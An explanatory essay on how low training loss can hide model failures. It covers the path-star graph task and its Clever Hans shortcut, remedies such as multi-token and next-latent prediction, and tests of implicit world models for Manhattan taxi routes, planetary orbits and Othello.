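| Node to predict | Node supplied just before it | Edges that start at the supplied node |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 17 5, 17 42, 17 76 |
| 91 | 5 | 5 91 |
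| 30 | 91 | 91 30 |

To predict 91 or 30, the model can ignore the goal and just find the one edge that starts at the supplied node, then output the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails even on new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs, because nobody supplies the correct first node when the model has to answer on its own. This differs from the network that sorted stars from moons by position, which failed only when the pictures changed.

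Looking up the edges at 17 leaves three candidates for the first node, and choosing between them requires tracing an arm back from the goal. Without the shortcut, predicting the later nodes would help the model learn to do this, because the second-to-last node is one step back from the goal, the node before it is two steps back, and so on. Once the model predicts these nodes using the shortcut, their loss is close to zero and they have almost no further influence on training. The model then has to learn the whole chain of steps from the first node alone.

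Suppose each arm has four nodes after the centre, so the first node is three steps back from the goal. If the network could learn any of ten simple operations for each step, there would be 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and only one would identify the first node. Getting two of the three steps right does not lower the loss, so training gets no signal from partial progress. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

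This argument explains why the first node could be hard to learn but does not prove that it must be. As Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, the correct operation is the same at every step, so a model biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten possibilities to search.

### 80% of tokens right, 20% of paths right

For example, on a graph with five arms and four nodes to predict on each, a model that has learned the shortcut but has to guess the first node would divide its probability equally among the five candidates.

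| Position after the centre | Probability of the correct node | Loss in nats | Accuracy under teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Average | | 0.40 | 80% |

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible names has a loss of 4.61 nats per token, and this model's loss is 91% lower. But it produces the right path only 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it enters a wrong arm and correctly follows that arm to its end.

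For d arms with n nodes each, such a model has an average loss of (ln d)/n and finds the right path one time in d. With two arms of 19 nodes, the loss is only 0.036 nats and 97% of tokens are correct, yet half the paths are wrong. Longer arms lower the average loss without making the model any better at finding the right path.

Two simple checks expose the failure. The first is loss by position, a per-subset loss that groups tokens by their place in the answer. It needs no reference model, and here it is 1.61 nats for the first node and zero for the rest. Since 1.61 is ln 5, this suggests that the model is guessing among five options. The second check is free generation, in which the tester runs a rollout and sees whether the model's path ends at the goal.

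The path-star model makes its mistake at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node and let GPT-Mini, a small transformer, generate the rest, its accuracy hardly fell even on arms about 40 nodes long. This failure differs from the gradual build-up of small errors over a long answer, where a model that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens will make at least one in 87% of 200-token answers.

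### The experiments

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini has 12 layers and started from random weights. GPT-2 large has 36 layers and had already been trained on ordinary text. Mamba uses a fixed-size state instead of attention. The table shows the percentage of test graphs for which each model generated the whole path correctly.

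| Arms | Nodes per arm | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

With 20 arms, the models struggled to fit even the training examples. On the other shapes, they reached perfect training accuracy but scored about 1/d on new graphs. The researchers gave the models that needed less compute up to 500 passes through the data, in case the skill appeared late, but it never did.

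To test for the shortcut, they supplied a random first node and let the model continue. On the first four shapes, the models followed the arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This shows that the models use the shortcut to predict the later nodes. A model that chose the correct arm could also use the shortcut afterwards, so the evidence that these models cannot choose an arm is their chance-level accuracy on whole paths.

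Two changes to training repaired the failure, at least in part. One reversed the answer, so that the model wrote the path from the goal to the centre. The model could then find each node with a single lookup from the one before, and all three models scored at least 96% on the first four shapes. The other, teacherless training, replaces the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens. The model then has no correct nodes to look up, so it has to predict the entire path from the edge list and the goal.

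Teacherless training raised GPT-2 large's accuracy from 19.4% to 99.0% on the five-arm graphs and from 10.3% to 97.8% on the ten-arm graphs. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs and Mamba solved none, mostly because they could not fit the training examples. GPT-2 large also failed on graphs with two arms of 19 nodes. On the five-arm graphs, it became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was learning to work back from the goal.

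The researchers also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node. With five arms, it scored 18.9%, which is still chance, so the later nodes were not interfering with learning the first one. The harm came from the training input giving the later nodes away, which kept the model from learning to find paths by predicting them.

### Memorised graphs and fresh graphs

Whether held-out loss gives any warning depends on the supply of training graphs. With a fixed sample, a large model can eventually memorise the first node of every training path. On a new graph, it is then often confident and wrong. Suppose it gives one first node a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, and its favourite is right one time in five. Its average loss on the first node is

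0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 4.61 ≈ 3.69 nats

which is more than twice the 1.61 nats of an honest guess. The average over the four positions rises from 0.40 to 0.92.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reports this pattern in small transformers trained on two million graphs. Training loss and held-out loss diverged while accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. A developer would recognise this as overfitting, but the usual fix of reverting to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would only recover a model that performs at chance.

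Frydenlund then discouraged memorisation by including the same graph more than once with different goals. With three, four or five arms, training and held-out loss stayed close in all 11 runs of the standard model. None of these runs learned the task, although their loss curves looked normal.

Generating new graphs throughout training prevents models from memorising them. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), small transformers were trained on 100 million graphs and still failed, even when each graph had just two arms and nine nodes. The models learned to spread their probability evenly over the possible first nodes. With two arms of four nodes each, the loss therefore falls to (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.17 nats per token and stalls there.

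You can recognize a stalled loss as a problem only if you know it should reach zero. Each path-star question has exactly one right answer, so any remaining loss is a fault in the model. Ordinary text contains real uncertainty, and a remaining loss of 0.17 nats could easily be mistaken for it.

### Does teacher forcing cause the failure?

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this failure to training with teacher forcing and suspect it causes similar failures elsewhere. Their example is a story whose ending depends on a secret the author must choose before writing the opening. A model could learn to write the ending from the earlier chapters it is given, without learning to plan the secret in advance. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

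Frydenlund's experiments show that teacher forcing is not enough to cause the failure. In the 2024 study, Frydenlund put the question before the graph and kept the edges of each arm together and in order, instead of shuffling them all. The standard model learned this version of the task in every run with two to five arms. But this version is easier, since the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal. With fully shuffled edges, a model with a separate encoder, which can read the edge list in both directions, sometimes learned the task under teacher forcing. It did best on graphs with three arms, where it learned the task in 45% of runs. Frydenlund also proved that a standard left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning one.

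The 2025 study found several ways to teach standard transformers to find paths in small graphs. One was to let the goal be any node on the arm, while still asking for the whole arm. If the goal is the first node, the model can copy it from the prompt. If the goal is the second node, the model must work back one step, and so on up to the full problem. This restores the graded exercises without removing the Clever Hans shortcut, so blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. Mixing arms of different lengths and hiding some of the answer in the training input worked for the same reason. Frydenlund concludes that models fail the original task because its training examples never break the problem into smaller parts.

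Results in the 2025 study also cast doubt on whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the two ends of every arm, in sorted order. It often wrote a correct first node but could not find the other end of the same arm, even though this doesn't require choosing between arms. With this setup, the model learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. It learned easily when trained instead to write the chosen arm backwards before answering. The hard part seems to be making several lookups in a row without writing down the intermediate results.

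None of these fixes worked reliably on larger graphs, and the results depended on the details of the set-up. Varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed sample, 100 possible names and the question after the graph, as in the original task. Frydenlund has shown that next-token training can teach this skill with suitable examples, but has not explained why breaking the problem into parts is necessary.

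### A graph stored in the weights

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the task in which ordinary next-token training succeeds. The model memorised the individual edges of one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes during training, each in both directions, and was never given a list of them in the prompt. It was also trained to write the paths to some of the goals, then tested on goals whose paths it had seen only as separate edges.

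Transformers and Mamba models both found the first node on these unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. They succeeded even when trained only on the first node of each practice path. GPT-2 large, which had the graph in its prompt, had stayed at chance under the same condition.

The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each node inside the model, appear to explain this. As the model memorised the edges, nodes on the same arm acquired similar embeddings, even when the model had no practice at finding paths. The model could then choose the first node of the path by finding the one whose embedding best matched the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that this arrangement could not develop, the models failed. In the original task, the node names are reshuffled for every graph, so no lasting arrangement of their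 embeddings can help.

### Training on more than the next token

Another remedy is to make each prediction cover more of the future. Multi-token prediction adds extra outputs to the model, so that at each position it predicts the next k tokens at once. The loss averages over all of them:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ ln pₘ(wₜ₊ₘ | w₁, …, wₜ), with m running from 1 to k

Here pₘ is the probability from the output that predicts m tokens ahead. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary loss. The model uses only the first output when it generates an answer, so any benefit comes from how the other outputs affected training.

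In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on star graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When they trained models to predict just two tokens ahead, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

They then tested whether the extra outputs help only by discouraging the Clever Hans shortcut. In their binary-tree version, the path branches at every intermediate node, so the supplied node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, which supports the idea that the shortcut had been limiting it. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

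A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests why. On a star with only one node between the centre and the goal, the output for two tokens ahead has to be the goal, which is in the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the node before it. With ordinary training, both layers have to become useful at the same time. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model trained on five-arm stars. Multi-token prediction also helped on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

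A related method hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to fill them in. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reached 100% accuracy on a two-arm star graph, against 50% for ordinary training. Adding copies of the training sequences with all their tokens in reverse order did not help (49%). Unlike reversing only the answer, adding these copies kept the original forward task in place.

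Next-latent prediction works on the model's internal activations instead of extra tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small second network alongside the transformer. This network predicts the transformer's final-layer activations at the next position from its final-layer activations at the current position and the next token. Training adjusts the transformer to make this prediction easier, which encourages the transformer to carry information about later tokens at earlier positions. The second network is not needed to generate answers.

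With the original 200,000 fixed examples and 100 names, next-latent prediction solved nearly all graphs of three shapes, the largest with seven arms of six nodes. Multi-token prediction and two other methods did not do so for all three shapes. Teoh and colleagues point out that earlier successes with the two other methods came from an easier set-up, with fresh graphs and only 50 names.

Held-out loss would be a poor way to choose among these training methods. Teoh and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On this kind of text, perplexity was 10.52 with ordinary training, 10.83 to 10.88 with next-latent prediction, and 10.90 to 11.00 with multi-token prediction, so the alternatives were 0.03 to 0.04 nats per token worse. In separate experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target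 number, models solved 33.1% of problems with ordinary training, up to 57.3% with multi-token prediction, and up to 58.7% with next-latent prediction. According to Huang and colleagues, multi-token prediction has also substantially improved results on mathematics and programming tests that require complex reasoning. On eight standard language tests, however, the average scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter models ranged only from 58.7% to 59.2% across the three methods.

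## Predicting taxi routes without a coherent street map

In the path-star task, the prompt lists every edge of the graph, but a model that learns to navigate a city from driving directions never sees the map and has to infer from the routes which streets exist and where they lead. A street map learned this way would be a world model, meaning an internal account of a domain's states and the rules for moving between them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time but failed tests that any consistent street map would pass.

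### Three sets of routes

The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each direction of travel counted separately. A training sequence contains an origin and a destination, then the moves between them as compass directions such as N, NW or E, and then an end token.

The researchers built three training sets. The first contains the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014. For the second, called noisy shortest paths, they added random traffic delays to the streets, in 50 different patterns, before finding the shortest route. The third contains random walks of 3 to 100 moves, which start at any intersection.

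| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

The researchers trained a small and a large model on each set and analysed whichever did better on held-out data. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The first model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

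### Why the usual tests are easy to pass

One common check, the next-token test, measures how often the model's top-ranked move is legal at the current intersection. All three models passed nearly 100% of the time. Another check trains a linear probe to read the current intersection from the model's activations, and the probe was correct for 91% to 99% of examples.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show that a model can score highly on the next-token test without using any information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

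Streets leave less room for error, but many intersections allow the same moves. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) grouped about 4,500 of the Manhattan intersections by their legal moves and found only 104 groups. A model that knows the right group can always predict a legal move, even if it misidentifies the intersection.

Held-out loss is only a slightly stricter test. Suppose a model always gives 1% of its probability to illegal moves and is otherwise perfect. This adds just 0.01 nats (−ln 0.99) to its loss on each move, but about 40% of the 50-move routes sampled from it would include an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have the right map if it is exactly right about the legal moves in every situation, but a model that is only nearly right about them can still have a map that is far from right.

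The linear probe has a different weakness, since the network may not use the information the probe finds. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore requires evidence that the network uses the information, and that the information isn't a trivial consequence of the data or task. Beckmann and colleagues tested a probe on the shortest-paths model, and it found the location 92% of the time. When they altered the activations along the probe's directions to signal a different intersection, the model moved as if it were there only 20.5% of the time. Even a probe that passed this second test would show which location the model represents, but not which streets it represents there.

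### Testing a map by its continuations

Vafa and colleagues based their tests on automata theory, the study of systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A tester can therefore check a model's map from its outputs alone, if the continuations are long enough.

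Take a toy city where every street is one-way, running east or south:

```
1 → 2 → 3
↓   ↓   ↓
4 → 5 → 6
↓   ↓   ↓
7 → 8 → 9
```

The sequence compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. From intersection 1, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to intersection 5, so a model with a coherent map must allow the same continuations after each. A model fails the test if it accepts "east, south" as a continuation of the first route but rejects it after the second.

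Sequence distinction tests whether a model distinguishes routes that end at different intersections. Intersections 2 and 5 both allow a move east or south, so a single move cannot distinguish them. "South, south" can, because it leads from 2 to 8 but runs off the map from 5. "East, south, south" and "south, east, south" also work from 2 but not from 5. Distinction recall is the share of these three continuations that the model accepts after a route to 2 and rejects after a route to 5. Among the continuations that the model accepts after only one of these routes, distinction precision is the share that the true map also allows only from that route's endpoint.

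Manhattan has too many possible continuations to check them all. For the compression test, the researchers took two random routes of equal length to the same intersection, with the same destination. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one route, then checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if any move fell below that threshold.

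| Model | Next move legal | Probe finds location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

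The random-walks model distinguishes different places almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. Comparing only the first move after each pair of routes gave a compression score of 100%. The inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations.

### A map with impossible streets

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, using routes between 6,400 random pairs of points. Where a route was valid, they drew the real streets. At an illegal move, they added a street in the stated direction, ending at the nearby intersection that made the largest number of the following moves legal. In the main version, they allowed at most four outgoing streets per intersection and no street longer than half a mile.

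The resulting map for the random-walks model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. Even with the invented streets, 1,987 of the 6,400 routes did not fit the map. The random pairs were harder than the original test pairs, and about 20% of this model's routes were invalid. To test whether random errors could produce such a map, the researchers took routes from the true map and mislabelled random moves so that the same share of routes contained an error. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors at this rate could not explain the faults in the model's map.

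### What detours do

To test whether the faults matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues made the models take detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with either a random legal move or the legal move with the lowest predicted probability. Every detour left the destination reachable within the length limit. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training set | Replacement move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
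|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | Least likely | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Least likely | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The drop in the 1% column came from replacing about one move in a hundred. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024), Vafa describes it as the result of closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment closed no streets. Routes in the shortest-paths data average about 38 moves, so only about a third of rides would have had any move replaced. The share of valid routes fell by about as much, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

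### Why random driving taught more

The random-walks model did best on every test of its map and was far more robust to detours. Its larger dataset is probably not the main reason. The noisy-shortest-paths model had the same architecture and processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walks model, but it did about as badly as the small model trained on plain shortest paths.

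Vafa suggests that random walks worked better because they are more varied. Shortest paths include only sensible moves, while random walks also include legal moves that no sensible driver would make. A model needs to have learned those moves to handle a detour. The researchers found the same advantage for random data in the board game Othello.

The random-walks model would almost certainly have the highest held-out loss if each model were tested on its own kind of data. A typical intersection has two legal moves, and guessing between two equally likely moves gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. A shortest path is almost fully determined by its origin and destination, so a good model's loss on it can be close to zero.

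### Objections to the tests

The shortest-paths model works for someone who only wants directions between ordinary points, and that person may not care whether its map is coherent. But a navigation system also has to handle closed roads and missed turns, and the two shortest-path models failed almost completely when a tenth of their moves were replaced. An incoherent map is also useless to anyone who hopes to recover the street map from the model, and Vafa and colleagues would like to do something similar with models of scientific data.

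A second objection concerns the 1% threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call it ad hoc. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a contradiction. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and concluded that every model remained incoherent. For the random-walks model, their own figures are less clear:

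| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.01%, this model does fairly well on all three measures. The other two models do badly on distinction at every threshold.

The compression test is also very strict. If the continuations average 50 moves, 30 of them contain 1,500 moves, and a pair passes only if every move does. Random mismatches on about one move in 2,200 would be enough to fail half the pairs. A model could therefore score 0.50 with a map that is right nearly everywhere.

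Balogh and Jelasity also note that next-token training on expert data gives a model no way to separate illegal moves from bad ones. Training on shortest paths does little to make a model assign probability to legal but wasteful moves, so part of such a model's low distinction recall may reflect its data. They propose a test that needs no probability threshold. It checks only whether the model's own choices stay legal while an adversary picks legal moves designed to make it fail. All 24 chess models they tested this way could be made to play illegal moves. One, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, and in 97% when its opponent was looking for its errors.

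Repeat studies show that models with higher compression scores aren't always more robust to detours. Teoh and colleagues trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of routes remained valid when random detours replaced 75% of moves. Next-latent prediction raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Another method, JTP, scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its routes remained valid under detours. A poor model can also score well on compression by making the same mistakes after both routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues measured compression of 0.40 early in a training run, when only 1.8% of the model's rides stayed on real streets.

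### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann and colleagues challenge the original conclusion most directly, by examining the activations of the random-walks model itself. They averaged its activations at each intersection to find a characteristic pattern. Using these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on held-out rides. Linear probes could also predict where a legal move would lead, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

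They then checked whether the model used this information. In 200 cases, they replaced the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. The model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection 93% of the time. Without the replacement, it never chose that move.

They attribute the illegal moves to the model losing track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the true intersection weakens, another can replace it. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so the next move is often legal even when the model has mistaken its position, and a next-token test then misses the error.

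A model with a good map could produce the same impossible streets as a model with a bad one if its representation of its current position were briefly wrong. It would continue the route as if it were at another intersection, and the drawing procedure would add a street to connect the two. The comparison with randomly mislabelled moves does not rule this out, because those errors did not involve a change in the represented position.

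Most illegal moves occur on long rides that are still far from their destination. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of those in held-out random walks but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map, and they account for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal move. The compression score also depends on distance from the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the shared intersection could still be identified from the model's activations in 99.8% of cases.

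The tests therefore put heavy weight on situations that are rare in training, but these situations still matter because distant destinations are common for taxis. Random walks in the held-out data start a median of 9 moves from their goal, while the random pairs in the map test are 32 moves apart and the real taxi trips average about 38 moves by the shortest route. Held-out loss on random walks gives almost no weight to the rides a navigation service would have to handle. However, a driver who took direct routes would seldom be 60 moves into a ride with 20 still to go.

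Losing track of position may explain only part of the model's failures. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. But compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. Reaching a distant goal also takes more than a map. When the researchers removed the model's internal signal for the direction of the goal, over 99% of its moves were still legal, but its success on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%.

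The defence also applies only to models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy-shortest-paths model. Their probes correctly predicted where a move would lead only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. For these two models, the internal evidence and the failed detours both indicate that a coherent map is missing. A different training objective may help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improved compression in a 12-layer model trained on the shortest-paths data.

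## Predicting planetary orbits without Newton's law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain the shape of the orbit. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

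After the taxi study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law or only something closer to Kepler's ellipses. The compression and distinction tests had checked the outputs of a finished model, but here the researchers trained the model further on small new tasks and studied how it generalised.

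### Accurate predictions of unseen orbits

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position as a token, without being given masses, velocities or forces.

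The table compares its mean squared error on new solar systems with that of two simple baselines.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Previous position | 0.000116 | 0.0404 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.0000374 |

The transformer's error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the better baseline's. At 100 steps, when the model was working from its own earlier predictions, its error was still about 1,100 times smaller.

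These results cannot show whether the model learned to calculate gravity or only to fit each orbit's ellipse and timing. The simulator ignored the pull between planets, so every planet followed an exact ellipse, and both methods would predict the held-out orbits equally well. As with the network that sorted stars from moons by position, splitting the held-out loss into groups would not reveal which method the model uses.

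### The inductive bias probe

Many different rules usually fit the same few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those rules over others. A physicist given a few measurements from an orbit would look for a rule based on masses, positions and velocities, and a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should also favor such rules.

The inductive bias probe tests for this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a new task. The researchers first specify the world model they want to test for, as a function φ that gives the true state φ(x) for each input x. When there are finitely many states, the procedure is:

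1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

No single prediction has to be correct, since the examples may not include every state. The researchers look for a pattern across the repetitions. Inputs in the same state should get the same prediction each time, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. Two scores measure this:

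R-IB = Pr[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − Pr[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here m is the fine-tuned model, and the probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over the random datasets. R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line and can move right or stay put. The sequences "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" end at position 3. The table shows what a flawed model might predict after fine-tuning on each possible labelling of the two positions.

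| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | right | right, stay | right, right | right, right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs that share a position. The predictions match in 6 of these 8 pairs, so R-IB is 0.75. Each row also has four pairs from different positions, and the predictions differ in 4 of these 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A perfect model would score 1 on R-IB but 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels are the same half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the published scores so that 1 is perfect.

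Both scores are needed. A model that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, while one that guesses at random has a good D-IB and a poor R-IB.

### Orbits that do not follow the state

The state of an orbit consists of continuous quantities, so the researchers adapted the procedure. Each new task was to predict a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For two inputs x and x′, they measured how far apart the predictions were on average across the 100 fine-tuned copies:

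d(x, x′) = average of (m(x) − m(x′))²

They computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and plotted the transformer's values against the oracle's. The points did not lie on a 45-degree line, as they would have if the transformer generalised like the oracle. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

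Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict a quantity taken directly from Newton's law, the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the time steps. The predicted forces were poor, even though every force should point at the sun. An oracle that copied from the two most similar known states did well with the same amount of data.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

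| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so they imply that the pull on a planet stays the same as it approaches its star. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law in every sample.

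The transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 predictions drawn at random from the same test set, so the five unrelated formulas are more likely to mean that no short formula fits the predictions than that the model switches between five laws.

A more serious difficulty is that the positions contain almost no information about a planet's mass. Light and heavy planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, but the force depends on the planet's mass, which the oracle received directly. Supplying the true force at two moments in each test system partly made up for this, because a model that had learned the law could have calculated the force at other moments from the planet's changing distance to the star.

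They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which both move noticeably, and supplied two known values in each trajectory. The points were still off the 45-degree line, and symbolic regression gave m₁/exp(r). Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Grouping states by their legal moves

The researchers also applied the probe to two domains with a finite number of states. In the first, called the lattice, an agent moves along a line of up to five positions. The second is Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board. The researchers trained five kinds of model to predict the next move, including two older designs, the RNN and the LSTM, that also carry a fixed-size state. The models' top prediction was legal every time on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

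The probe scores were much lower. For Othello, the table splits D-IB according to whether the two boards allow the same set of moves.

| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB, same legal moves | Othello D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
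| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

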